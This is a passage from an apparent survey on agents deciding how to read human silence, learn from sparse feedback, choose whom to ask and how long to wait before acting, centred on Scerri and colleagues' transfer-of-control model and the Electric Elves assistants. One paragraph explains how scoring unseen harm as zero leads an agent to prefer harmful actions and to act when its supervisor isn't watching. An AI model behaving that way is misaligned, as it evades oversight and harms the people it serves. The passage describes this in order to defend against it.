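The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of objectors keep quiet. If people who object are as likely to keep quiet as people who approve, the agent learns nothing from silence, even when she has read the notice. If 80% of objectors keep quiet, perhaps because the letter was their own boss's idea, silence lowers the probability of approval to 87%. The agent has little data on how often objectors keep quiet, because objections are rare and silent ones don't appear in its log. Even if the 98% is well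 founded, it only predicts that she would approve, and the agent still doesn't have her permission.

In statistics, data are missing at random if, given everything observed, the probability of the gaps doesn't depend on the missing values (Rubin, 1976, *Inference and Missing Data*). An analyst using Bayesian or likelihood methods can then usually ignore the process that caused the gaps. If the probability does depend on the missing values, the data are missing not at random, and ignoring that process biases the conclusions. In HARPS, the drone operator's answers are missing at random by assumption. The office workers' silences depend on the robot's unknown position, and the manager's depend on her opinion, so neither an office robot nor the letter-writing agent can safely ignore them.

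The bias can make an agent underestimate how often the user approves. Suppose the agent sends 100 such notices and the manager reads them all. With the numbers above, she approves 36, objects to 9 and leaves 55 unanswered. An agent that counts only the replies will conclude that she approves of 80% of its letters, when the true figure is 90%, because she is more likely to reply when she objects.

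The agent can't correct this mistake from the log alone, because the log would look the same whether she approved in all 55 silent cases or objected in all of them. Her approval rate could be anywhere from 36% to 91%. To narrow the range, the agent could pick a few silent cases at random and ask her what she thought.

### Does silence signal assent?

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker may take silence for agreement when nothing else is known about the listener. Sanford Goldberg, in *Conversational Pressure* (2020), argues that speakers may do so by default. When someone makes an assertion in an ordinary cooperative conversation, the people present will rely on it unless somebody objects. A listener who rejects the assertion therefore has a reason to say so. Since everyone knows this, the others may take her silence as acceptance unless they have reason to explain it another way.

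Jennifer Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), denies that silence can be taken as agreement by default. People keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect that nobody will believe them, or have objected too often in vain. *The Duty to Object* (2020) adds that whether a person ought to speak up depends on her social status and on what others in the group are doing. If objecting is much harder on some people than on others, the people with the most to object to may also be the least likely to speak up.

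Both positions are consistent with the calculation for the notice. Goldberg describes a social norm that would keep the chance of a silent objection low, and Lackey describes conditions that make it high. They disagree about what to assume before having evidence about the particular person.

For a software agent, Lackey's position is the safer starting point. Goldberg allows other explanations for silence to defeat his default, but an agent can rarely tell whether they apply, and they are common when people work remotely, as in Cramton's student teams. Goldberg's argument also concerns people who are taking part in a conversation, and a manager who hasn't read the agent's message is not yet taking part in one. An agent can still learn that a particular manager reliably objects when she disagrees, and then give her silence more weight as a sign of agreement.

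### What trainers mean by giving no feedback

The best evidence on how people differ comes from experiments in which they train a learning agent by rewarding and punishing it. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked volunteers to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could then reward the dog with one key, punish it with another, or do nothing.

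Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, counted how often trainers responded to right and wrong moves in 227 training sessions. In 125 sessions, trainers usually rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93, they usually responded to both. In six, they mostly punished wrong moves and ignored right ones, and in three they rarely responded. Silence therefore usually meant "wrong" in the largest group and "right" in the group of six.

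These proportions depend on who the trainers are. The study had recruited volunteers from dog-training forums, and dog trainers often work with treats alone. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught the same task to a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. They responded to both right and wrong moves in 86% of 519 sessions and ignored wrong moves in only 11%.

Loftin and colleagues model a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges a move with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ after a move she considers right, and with probability μ⁻ after one she considers wrong. The chances of silence are then

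after a right move: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after a wrong move: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

For example, a dog trainer might misjudge one move in ten and ignore 10% of the moves she considers right and 90% of those she considers wrong. She would then be silent after 18% of right moves and 82% of wrong ones. If the dog thought its move had a 50% chance of being right, her silence would lower that to 18%. With a trainer who has the opposite habits, silence would raise it to 82%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻, the rates at which the trainer ignores the two kinds of move, are equal, the dog learns nothing from silence, as in HARPS.

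They built two learning algorithms on this model. The first, SABL, needs to know the trainer's habits in advance, and in the user studies it assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, so it ignored silences. The second, I-SABL, infers the habits during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which moves are right in some situations, the algorithm can check whether silences in those situations tend to follow right or wrong moves. It then scores each possible move in a situation as

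A × (rewards − punishments) + B × silences,

where A is positive and the sign of B depends on the habits it has inferred. For a trainer who mostly rewards, B is negative and each silence counts against the move.

In a study with 43 users, 26 of whom completed at least one session, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. All the participants came from dog-training forums, which favours I-SABL because it can learn from ignored mistakes. The gain would probably be smaller with trainers who had the Mechanical Turk workers' habits. In simulations where the trainer responded to everything, I-SABL did about as well as SABL, so the ability to learn from silence did little harm to performance.

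The inference works only while the trainer keeps the same strategy. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a related paper on the user studies, makes this condition explicit. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions. A few at first only rewarded correct moves and later also punished mistakes, perhaps because mistakes had become rare by then.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) raises a broader objection to SABL's assumption that feedback depends only on the latest move. Trainers may also respond to the agent's overall performance and praise it less as it improves. Silence after a good move then comes to mean that the agent has already learned it, and an algorithm that still treats silence as a sign of error would unlearn the move.

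Trainers also stop paying attention. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) mentions separate work on trainers who may not be watching. Inattention has the same effect as an unread notice. If the trainer in the example above watches only half the time, silence lowers the chance that a move was right from 50% to 39% rather than to 18%.

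### Scoring silence as zero

Many learning algorithms treat human feedback as a number to maximise, with +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment. They also need a number for silence, and zero looks neutral. Loftin and colleagues tested two algorithms that average the feedback for each move, one of which counted silences as zero while the other left them out.

The algorithm that counted zeros learned the whole task in 19% of sessions, and the one that left them out did so in 17%, so the experiment does not show that counting them is worse. SABL, which also ignored silences, learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, so its advantage must have come from other differences. It treats feedback as evidence about which move is right, and it uses only the trainer's last key press after each move, so the trainer can correct a mistake.

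Counting silence as zero can still do damage by diluting what the agent has already learned. If a right move is rewarded once and then met with silence nine times, its average falls to 0.1, below the average of 1 for a wrong move that the trainer rewarded once by accident. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was mistaken, so such accidents are common enough to matter.

The more serious problem arises when the supervisor isn't always watching. Suppose one action does 10 points of harm and the supervisor sees it half the time, while another does 6 points of harm and she always sees it. If unseen harm counts as zero, the first action scores −5 on average and the second −6, so the agent learns to prefer the more harmful one. If the agent can influence whether she is watching, it learns to act when she isn't.

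*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by separating the reward an action earns from the reward the agent sees. A second process, such as a supervisor who comes and goes, determines whether the reward is visible. When it isn't, the agent receives a symbol for "unobserved" instead of a number, but its goal is still to maximise all rewards, seen and unseen. It can estimate an action's value from times when someone was watching and apply that estimate when nobody is.

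This requires someone to watch each kind of action at least some of the time. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour and colleagues, 2025) has the agent plan as if any reward it can never observe had its worst possible value. That protects the agent against hidden harm, but it may also make it avoid harmless actions that nobody ever comments on.

### Learning whom to ask

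When several people could answer, the agent also has to choose whom to ask. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive Learning*, studied this choice for a program that buys labels for its training data. Earlier work on such programs had mostly assumed a single expert who always answers, is always right and charges the same for every question. Donmez and Carbonell considered people who sometimes don't answer, people who sometimes answer wrongly, and people whose price depends on the question's difficulty. The program chooses the question and the person together, weighing the expected gain from an answer against its price.

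Which colleague an agent should ask depends on how much the answer is worth. Suppose one colleague always replies, and asking deducts 5 points from the agent's score. Another replies 60% of the time, and asking her deducts 1 point whether she replies or not. Any answer either of them gives is correct. If the answer is worth 20 points, asking the first colleague gains 15 points on average and asking the second gains 11, so the first is the better choice. If the answer is worth 8 points, the average gains are 3 and 3.8, so the second is better.

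Donmez and Carbonell's program learns which questions a person who sometimes stays silent will answer. It first groups similar questions and asks her one typical question from each group. It raises its estimate that she will answer similar questions if she replies, and lowers it if she doesn't. Her silence is thus evidence about which subjects she will deal with, which a single availability figure for each person would not show.

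*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) focuses on the quality of the answers. An agent receives suggested actions from an adviser of unknown reliability. The adviser suggests action σ in state s with a probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, σ)), where Q is the long-run value of the action and λ measures how reliable the adviser is. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an adviser with λ = 0 picks at random, one with λ = 1 picks the best action 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 does so more than 99% of the time.

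The agent keeps a probability for each of five adviser types, from λ = 0 to λ = 10, and updates them with every suggestion. Suppose it knows the three values and considers only λ = 0 and λ = 5 (a good adviser) to be possible, with equal probability. If the adviser suggests the best action, the probability that she is good rises to 75%. If she suggests the worst one, it falls to about 0.01%, because a good adviser would almost never do so. In practice the agent is often unsure about the state too, so a surprising suggestion may mean either that the adviser is bad or that she has seen something the agent hasn't.

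Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this in simulation, using a game where the agent chases a fleeing target and each question uses a turn. Without advice, the agent averaged −10.8 points per round.

| Agent | Questions per round, random adviser | Points, random adviser | Questions per round, good adviser (λ = 5) | Points, good adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes a good adviser | 21.6 | −15.0 | 3.5 | −7.3 |
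| Learns the type, assumes it is fixed | 0.3 | −11.3 | 3.2 | −7.4 |
| Learns the type, assumes it may change | 5.8 | −12.6 | 3.0 | −7.4 |

Learning let the agent avoid most of the losses from bad advice and made almost no difference to its results when the advice was good. Assuming that the adviser may change helped in other tests, where the quality of her advice did change, but it also makes the agent forget what it has learned. With an assumed 5% chance of a change at each step, the agent's estimate of the adviser fades almost completely in about 33 steps, roughly one round of the game, so it keeps going back to an adviser it should have given up on.

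In a second test, a game about collecting rock samples, agents lost a point for each question. The learning agents never asked anything, even when the adviser was excellent. An agent that assumed the adviser was good asked two or three questions per round and scored 11.8 with the best adviser, compared with 10.2 for an agent without advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the learning agents' choice not to ask as rational given their initial doubts. But an agent that never asks can't discover that its doubts are wrong, so it would need either a smaller penalty for some early questions or more initial trust in the adviser.

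In their model, asking always produces a suggestion. They also tested an adviser that suggested a direction only when the target was close to certain walls and the agent wasn't. The learning agents still scored about −7.4, compared with −10.8 without advice. As in the HOP-POMDP, the adviser's silences also carried information about where the target was, but the published model has no term for this information.

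In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) use what happened after past interventions instead of separate estimates of availability and accuracy. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain while a remote operator supervises. It can carry on alone or send an alert, and the operator can respond by marking a point for it to drive to. They trained a neural network on records of 134 simulated missions to decide when to send an alert and to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after an intervention.

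Unusually, the training reward for an unanswered alert depends on whether the robot needed help. The robot loses a point if it gets going again by itself, because the alert was unnecessary, and gains a point if it stays stuck, because the alert was justified. This is fairer than scoring every silence as zero, but it gives the robot no reason to stop alerting an operator who has gone home, since a stuck robot loses a point for each step without progress and gains one for each ignored alert.

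The simulated tests could not reveal such a problem because the simulated operators always responded at once, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. They then ran a study in which 20 people, mostly novices, each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object detections. In one session the robot sent no alerts, in another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds, and in the third it used the learned policy.

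| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The differences in all four rows were statistically significant. The robot also recovered about three seconds faster after alerts from the learned policy than after those from the fixed rules, but that difference could have been due to chance.

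With the learned policy, 37% of alerts still led to no intervention or to one that didn't help. The published success rate combines these two cases, which need different fixes. If operators missed the alerts, the robot should make the alerts more noticeable or send them when the operator is less busy. If operators responded but the robot stayed stuck, it should ask someone more skilled or give the operator a better view of the problem.

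## Deciding how long to wait and who decides next

An agent that can estimate when a reply will come and how good it will be can compare waiting with its alternatives. Scerri and colleagues make this comparison for plans with several steps, such as asking the manager, postponing the deadline if she doesn't reply, giving her the extra time, and finally deciding without her. Such a plan, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, is a sequence of control transfers and deadline extensions that the agent follows until someone makes the decision.

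### Writing down a strategy

In this notation, A gives the decision to the agent, H gives it to the human, and D extends the deadline. A number in brackets is the agent's maximum wait, here in minutes.

| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the human and waits as long as it takes |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides itself |
| HDHA | Asks, extends the deadline if no answer comes, leaves the decision with the human for longer, then decides itself |

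The agent carries out only as much of a strategy as it needs. Under HDHA, for example, if the manager answers promptly, the agent never extends the deadline. When a strategy doesn't specify times, Scerri and colleagues assume the agent uses those with the highest expected utility. A strategy can involve several people, but the agent asks them one at a time.

### The expected-utility formulas

Let Q_H(t) and Q_A(t) be the decision quality of the human and the agent at time t. Both can change, for instance when the agent finds more information. W(t) is the loss caused by waiting until time t, p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and N(t) is the probability that no reply has come by time t, including the share n of requests that never get one.

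An agent that decides at once gets

EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0).

An agent that waits indefinitely gets the quality of the human's answer minus the wait cost, averaged over all the times when the answer might come:

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt − n·W(∞).

W(∞) is the total wait cost if no decision is ever made. It is finite if the cost stops growing at a deadline and infinite if it doesn't. The published formula omits this last term, which makes no difference for the people Scerri and colleagues model because they always reply eventually. But without the term, the calculated wait cost for a person who never replies would be zero.

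An agent that waits until time T and then decides itself gets

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T p(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T)[Q_A(T) − W(T)].

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the other term covers silence up to T.

A deadline extension moves the clock back by v minutes at a price of c. If the agent extends the deadline at time e, its total loss from waiting until a later time t becomes

W*(t) = W(e) + W(t − v) − W(e − v) + c.

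This is the loss up to the extension, plus the loss since then at the rates that applied v minutes earlier, plus the price. The value of HDHA is then

EU(HDHA) = ∫₀^e p(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫ₑ^T p(t)[Q_H(t) − W*(t)] dt + N(T)[Q_A(T) − W*(T)].

These signs follow the paper's table of formulas. The running text has the opposite signs on the two shifted terms, which would mean that the agent gains by waiting after an extension.

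### How long to wait for the manager

In a faster version of the report example, the manager is usually at her desk. Her choice of data source is worth 10 points, the agent's own choice is worth 6, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 points. Suppose first that she always replies, at a constant rate of 0.2 per minute. Her reply then takes five minutes on average, so waiting until she replies is worth an average of 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points.

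With these numbers, the agent does best to wait without a timeout. The formula for H(T)A becomes 7.5 − 1.5e^(−0.2T), which is 6 when the agent acts at once and rises towards 7.5 as the timeout gets longer. Each further minute of waiting gives the agent roughly a 20% chance of an answer worth 4 points more than its own choice, so it gains 0.8 points on average and loses 0.5 to the delay. Because the reply rate never changes, waiting remains worthwhile however long the agent has already waited.

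Now suppose that 20% of requests never get an answer and the other 80% follow the same curve. The reply rate then falls as the silence continues. To find the best timeout, take the derivative of the expected utility with respect to T. With constant decision qualities, it is

N(T) × [reply rate × (Q_H − Q_A) − wait cost per minute].

The agent should therefore stop when the reply rate times the quality gap has fallen to the wait cost per minute. In the example, this happens at a reply rate of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 per minute. The reply rate after T minutes of silence is

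0.16x / (0.2 + 0.8x), where x = e^(−0.2T).

Setting this equal to 0.125 gives x = 0.417, so T = −ln(0.417) / 0.2, or about 4.4 minutes.

With this timeout, the probability that the manager answers in time is 0.8 × (1 − 0.417), or 47%. An answer in time adds 4 points to the 6 the agent could have had without waiting, so the average gain is 1.87 points. The agent waits 3.2 minutes on average, which subtracts 1.60 points. The strategy's expected value is therefore 6 + 1.87 − 1.60, or about 6.26 points.

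If the agent's own choice is worth only 2 points, the quality gap is 8, and the agent should wait until the reply rate drops to 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 per minute. This gives x = 0.114 and a timeout of about 10.9 minutes. This strategy is worth 4.81 points, compared with 2 for acting at once.

| Timeout in minutes | Every request gets an answer, agent's choice worth 6 | 20% never get one, agent's choice worth 6 | 20% never get one, agent's choice worth 2 |
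|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6.49 | 6.20 | 3.25 |
| 4.4 | 6.88 | 6.26 | 4.13 |
| 10.9 | 7.33 | 5.97 | 4.81 |
| 20 | 7.47 | 5.18 | 4.32 |
| 60 | 7.50 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

In the third column, asking with the best timeout leaves the agent only 0.26 points better off than acting alone, and the formulas leave out the harm of interrupting the manager. If that harm is more than 0.26 points, the agent shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't wait at all if more than 37.5% of requests never get an answer, because the reply rate is then below 0.125 from the start.

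Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, derived the same stopping rule for callers on hold who can't see how long the queue is. In their model, callers compare the reply rate with the cost of waiting divided by the benefit of being served. If the rate is constant or rising, a rational caller hangs up at once or never. Real callers often hang up after a while, so Mandelbaum and Shimkin added a chance that the call will never be answered, which eventually makes the rate fall. They cite old records from Stockholm, where some subscribers who misdialled never heard a ringing tone and could have waited indefinitely.

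The rule can also go wrong if the reply rate rises before it falls. The rate may then cross the critical level twice, and the upward crossing is the worst time to give up. Suppose the manager can't answer during the last two minutes of a phone call and then replies at the constant rate of 0.2 per minute. An agent that looked only at the next minute would act at once, since no reply can come. But waiting is worth 6.5 points (7.5 minus 1 for the two-minute delay), while acting at once is worth 6. With these numbers, the agent should wait if the call has up to three minutes left.

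A finite timeout can also come from the wait cost. Scerri and colleagues work through a case with a constant reply rate ρ and a wait cost of ωe^(ωt), where a long delay does far more damage than a short one. Setting the reply rate times the quality gap equal to the growth of this cost gives

T = ln(ρ(Q_H − Q_A) / ω²) / ω.

With a reply rate of 0.2, a quality gap of 4 and ω = 0.2, the agent should stop waiting after 15 minutes. At that point, the penalty for waiting is growing by 0.8 points a minute, which equals the agent's expected gain per minute from waiting longer.

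### Taking the decision back

Scerri and colleagues prove three lemmas that help an agent narrow down the possible strategies. The first covers strategies that leave the decision with a human. Such a strategy should end with the agent taking the decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting indefinitely from then on exceeds the difference between the human's decision quality and the agent's.

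In the report example with a constant reply rate, the expected penalty for further waiting is always 2.5 points, less than the quality gap of 4, so the agent should never take the decision back. If 20% of requests never get an answer and no deadline limits the penalty, the expected penalty for waiting indefinitely is infinite, so the agent must take the decision back at some point, whatever the quality gap. The best time to do so comes from the stopping rule, not the lemma.

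The lemma's printed condition must be corrected before use, because it uses the reply probabilities from when the agent asked. An agent that has already waited needs the probabilities given that the user has not yet replied.

If the reply rate is constant and the wait cost doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the human, even if the total wait cost could become large. A timeout is therefore not necessarily safer than waiting.

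### When an extension pays

By the second lemma, adding a deadline extension to an otherwise unchanged strategy is worthwhile if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the cost of the extension. An extension can also make it worthwhile to wait for someone the agent would otherwise not wait for, so the agent should recalculate the best timeout with the extension included.

An extension helps when the penalty for each minute of waiting is about to rise, but is wasted if that penalty is constant. With a flat penalty of 0.5 points a minute, moving the clock back by 15 minutes doesn't change the penalty for the next minute, and the agent still incurs a penalty for the extension itself.

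Suppose the report is for a board meeting, and the agent asks the manager just as the meeting is due to start. Waiting had no penalty before, but each minute now loses 1 point because the board is sitting idle. The agent can postpone the start by 15 minutes, during which waiting again has no penalty. The manager's choice is still worth 10 points and the agent's 6, and she always replies eventually, at a constant rate.

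| Her average reply time | Best plan without an extension | Value of that plan | Gain from the extension, before its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Act at once | 6 | 0.47 |
| 30 minutes | Act at once | 6 | 1.57 |
| 10 minutes | Act at once | 6 | 3.11 |
| 4 minutes | Act at once or wait | 6 | 3.91 |
| 2 minutes | Wait | 8 | 2.00 |
| 1 minute | Wait | 9 | 1.00 |

The gain is largest for middling response probabilities. If the manager takes two hours on average, she probably won't answer in the extra 15 minutes either. If she takes one minute, the agent would lose only 1 point on average by letting the board wait, so the extension can't save more than that. Because the extension uses up 1.5 points, it is worthwhile if her average reply time is between 1.5 and about 32 minutes. Scerri and colleagues also found that the gain peaked at middling probabilities in their own calculation, which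 used an exponentially growing penalty for waiting.

The third lemma shows that no fixed number of extensions is always best. For any number, some combination of wait costs, reply probabilities and decision qualities makes exactly that many extensions optimal.

In the board meeting example, the number of worthwhile extensions depends on how the penalty changes from one to the next. Suppose the manager takes ten minutes to reply on average and her reply rate stays constant, so an unanswered extension doesn't change her chance of replying during the next one. If every extension carries a penalty of 1.5 points, the agent should keep extending until she replies. But the board would probably resent each postponement more than the last. If the penalty starts at 1.5 points and rises by half a point each time, the agent should extend up to four times, because a fifth extension would gain only 3.11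 points and carry a penalty of 3.5. If the penalty doubles each time, the agent should stop after two.

The chance that a reply will never come limits how many times it is worth extending the wait, even when the penalty for each extension stays the same. If 20% of requests never get an answer, the first extension gains 2.49 points. If it ends without a reply, the probability that none will ever come has risen from 20% to 53%, and a second extension would gain only 1.47 points. With a penalty of 1.5 points per extension, one extension is best.

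Scerri and colleagues mention two other limits on the value of extensions. If the wait cost is accelerating, the first extension slows its growth, so a second one saves less. Once the deadline has passed and the cost has stopped growing, an extension has no value.

### How often the best strategy has several steps

The lemmas don't show how often a complicated strategy is worth using. Scerri and colleagues tested this with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision makers. Each had a random constant reply rate and a random decision quality. One agent in each group could answer instantly but made the worst decisions. The penalty for waiting grew exponentially, at a rate that varied from group to group. The length of a deadline extension and the penalty for using one were also random.

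In about 70% of cases, the optimal strategy had more than one action. When the wait cost grew very slowly, most optimal strategies had a single action, handing the decision to the best decision maker and waiting. When it grew fast, most had two actions, with the agent giving the best decision maker a brief chance and then acting itself. At rates in between, the lengths varied much more, and some strategies included several transfers and extensions. The longest optimal strategies usually had fewer than eight actions.

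The 70% depends on the ranges from which Scerri and colleagues drew their random numbers, so it doesn't estimate how often real agents need several steps. The exponential wait cost also favours strategies that take the decision back, because it eventually outweighs any benefit of waiting longer. The figure doesn't measure the size of the benefit either, since a six-step strategy counts as optimal even if it beats "ask, wait, then act" by a fraction of a point. The experiment does make it hard to defend a single rule for all cases, because the best strategy changed with how fast the wait cost grew.

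### If the forecast is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the agent knows the response-time distribution. In the report example, underestimating the chance of a reply does much less harm than overestimating it. An agent that expects 20% of requests to go unanswered, when all are answered, will stop waiting after 4.4 minutes and score 6.88 points instead of 7.5. An agent that expects every request to be answered, when 20% are not, will wait forever whenever the manager never replies, losing 30 points an hour.

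A longer strategy offers some protection when an agent has misjudged the person, because the agent has an alternative to waiting. Scerri and colleagues compared HDHA with waiting indefinitely and found that the expected utility of HDHA fell much less sharply when replies were slow and wait costs were high.

If the agent has no forecast, it can use a rule from the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis at a fixed daily price or buy them, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she rents until she has spent about the price of the skis and then buys them, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid if she had known the number of days. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) and *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) extend this rule to skiers who have a forecast of unknown accuracy.

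For the report agent, waiting is like renting and settling for its own choice is like buying. Its own choice scores 4 points lower than the manager's, and each minute of waiting loses 0.5 points, so the two losses are equal after eight minutes. In the worst case, the agent stops waiting then and the manager would have answered just afterwards. The agent has lost 8 points, 4 by waiting and 4 by deciding itself, whereas acting at once would have lost only 4. The guarantee applies to these losses, measured against the score with an immediate answer from the manager, and not to the total score.

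In this example, with 20% of requests unanswered, the eight-minute rule is worth 6.16 points, only 0.10 less than the optimal timeout, even though it uses no information about when people reply. An agent with only a few past requests to learn from could reasonably start with it.

A forecast can still improve on the rule if it includes the whole distribution. Kim and Fan give an example in which skis cost 3 units to buy and 1 unit a day to rent, and the skier will ski for one day with a probability of 80% and for five days with a probability of 20%. Buying at once costs 3 units, renting throughout costs 1.8 on average, and renting for one day before buying costs 1.6 on average. Similarly, if most replies come within a minute and the rest take much longer, the agent should wait a minute and then act. It couldn't work out that timeout from the average reply time alone.

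To guard against a bad forecast, Kim and Fan restrict the calculated best time to buy to a range around the break-even point b, from λb to b/λ, where the skier chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the report agent's timeout must lie between 4 and 16 minutes. This range includes the optimal 4.4 minutes, and an agent that wrongly believed every request gets an answer would stop after 16 minutes instead of waiting forever. But the worst possible loss rises from twice to three times the loss with hindsight.

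Cui and Dinitz instead have the skier wait somewhat longer than the forecast suggests before buying. A small forecast error can cause a large loss if many replies are due just before the timeout. Suppose the agent expects an answer at five minutes and stops waiting then. If the answer comes ten seconds later, the agent has waited five minutes and still loses the quality the reply would have added, though waiting another ten seconds would have added almost no delay. Their method also cuts the wait short once the forecast gives a longer season very little probability, which limits the loss from a badly wrong forecast. They prove that no method that does as well with accurate forecasts can have a substantially better worst case.

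### Other decisions and other work

Scerri and colleagues assume that the agent faces a single, isolated decision, but they acknowledge that handing many decisions to the same person makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. The reply rate then depends on earlier questions from the agent and perhaps from other agents. An agent that calculates each timeout separately will ask too often, because it ignores how each question delays answers to the others.

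The stopping rule also treated the agent as idle while it waited. An agent that can use the time to improve its own decision should count that improvement as a benefit of waiting. Wang and colleagues analyse an agent that can search old records for the answer both before and after it asks. The agent's best policy has two limits on the number of failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching once the question is pending. In one example, an agent with a pending question keeps searching while the human is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

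The penalty for asking does not affect that second limit, because the agent has already incurred it. Before the agent asks, a large enough penalty makes it search beyond five failures, since finding the answer would still let it avoid asking.

### Losses that have no agreed price

The expected-utility formulas require a number for every loss, and even a very large number doesn't stop the agent from acting. Suppose the agent's own choice could do so much damage that its decision quality is −990 points, 1,000 below the manager's. If 20% of requests go unanswered and the wait cost grows without limit, the agent still acts after about 37 minutes under the stopping rule. A manager who hasn't replied by then almost certainly never will, and waiting forever would lose more points than the damage.

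This absurd result comes from leaving out the option to stop. The quality gap should compare the human's answer with the best available fallback, which may not be the agent's own choice. If the agent can save both versions of the figures and send nothing, and that outcome is worth zero, the gap is only 10 points. The agent should then wait about 12.4 minutes and, if no reply comes, stop without choosing a version. A strategy built only from H, A and D can't include this option unless the agent treats stopping as one of its possible decisions.

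Some losses can't be weighed against minutes of waiting, or a user may refuse to let the agent make certain decisions. For these cases, Scerri and colleagues let users forbid actions or situations. The planning algorithm first looks for plans with no chance of breaking a prohibition, then for those that satisfy the most of the user's requirements, and only then compares expected utility. Because prohibitions come first, the agent can't justify a forbidden action by the harm that waiting would cause.

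A prohibition also rules out any earlier step that could lead to a violation. If the manager forbids the agent from sending the board any figures she hasn't approved, the agent also must not schedule them to be sent automatically at noon, because she might not reply by then. The algorithm finds these steps by working backwards from the forbidden action.

The guarantee holds only for events included in the model. If the model omits the fact that saving a file in a shared folder also publishes it, the algorithm can't guarantee that the agent won't publish the file that way. A prohibition also needs an acceptable fallback. An agent forbidden to choose for itself could still extend the deadline, ask someone else or stop, but if it has no such option and the manager never replies, it will be stuck.

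### If the action can be undone

The formulas treat the agent's decision as final. Scerri and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the user reverse it later. Their model extends easily to this case.

Suppose the report agent can pick a source at once, finish the charts and leave its question open. If the manager later prefers the other source, it rebuilds them. Let u be the average cost of switching after she answers, including any harm done in the meantime and counting zero when she agrees with the agent. Acting early no longer forfeits the quality gap if she replies later. It costs only u. The agent should therefore stop waiting when

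reply rate × u = wait cost per minute.

With 20% of requests unanswered, the reply rate starts at 0.16 per minute. If u is less than 0.5 / 0.16, or about 3.1 points, the agent should act immediately. With u = 1, acting immediately is worth 6 + 0.8 × (4 − 1) = 8.4 points, compared with 6.26 for the best timeout when the decision is final. The agent no longer loses points by waiting, and it still benefits from her answer if one comes.

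This assumes that the agent can make the change whenever she answers. If it can do so only in the first ten minutes, after which its choice stands, there is a 69% chance that she answers in time, and acting at once is worth 8.1 points. The calculation also assumes that she answers as readily as before, but she may put the question off once she sees that the report is finished.

Often only part of a task is reversible. The report agent should make its own choice and build the charts immediately. It can't undo sending the report, so it should treat that as a separate decision with its own timeout and fallback.

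## A deployed case: the Electric Elves office assistants

Scerri and colleagues developed their theory of control transfer after a simpler design failed in their own office. The Electric Elves were software agents that ran around the clock at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June 2000. Each researcher had a personal agent named Friday, which could move a meeting when its user was running late, answer invitations to present at the group's research meetings, and order lunch.

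*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how the assistant Friday tracked its user by combining her calendar and computer activity with infrared signals indoors and a GPS receiver outdoors. When she seemed likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday asked her whether to cancel it, delay it or let the others begin without her. It sent the question to a dialog box on her workstation, a Palm VII handheld or a mobile phone.

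Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. She usually knew, but Friday had to guess from her location. If it told the other agents nothing, her colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room, but a wrong guess could lead it to cancel a meeting she was about to attend.

### Learned rules and a five-minute timeout

The first version had no model of whether or when a user would reply. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, such as the meeting's time and the number of people attending. It asked the user what she wanted done and whether it could make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, used her answers to build two decision trees, which are sequences of tests that end in a recommendation. One recommended the action, and the other recommended whether to ask the user first.

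*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports an early two-week trial of the trees with five people and plots the results for two of them. One user's agent made no more errors after ten meetings, and that user let it make every decision. The other user's agent kept making errors, apparently because the user handled each meeting differently, and this user did not let it make any decisions.

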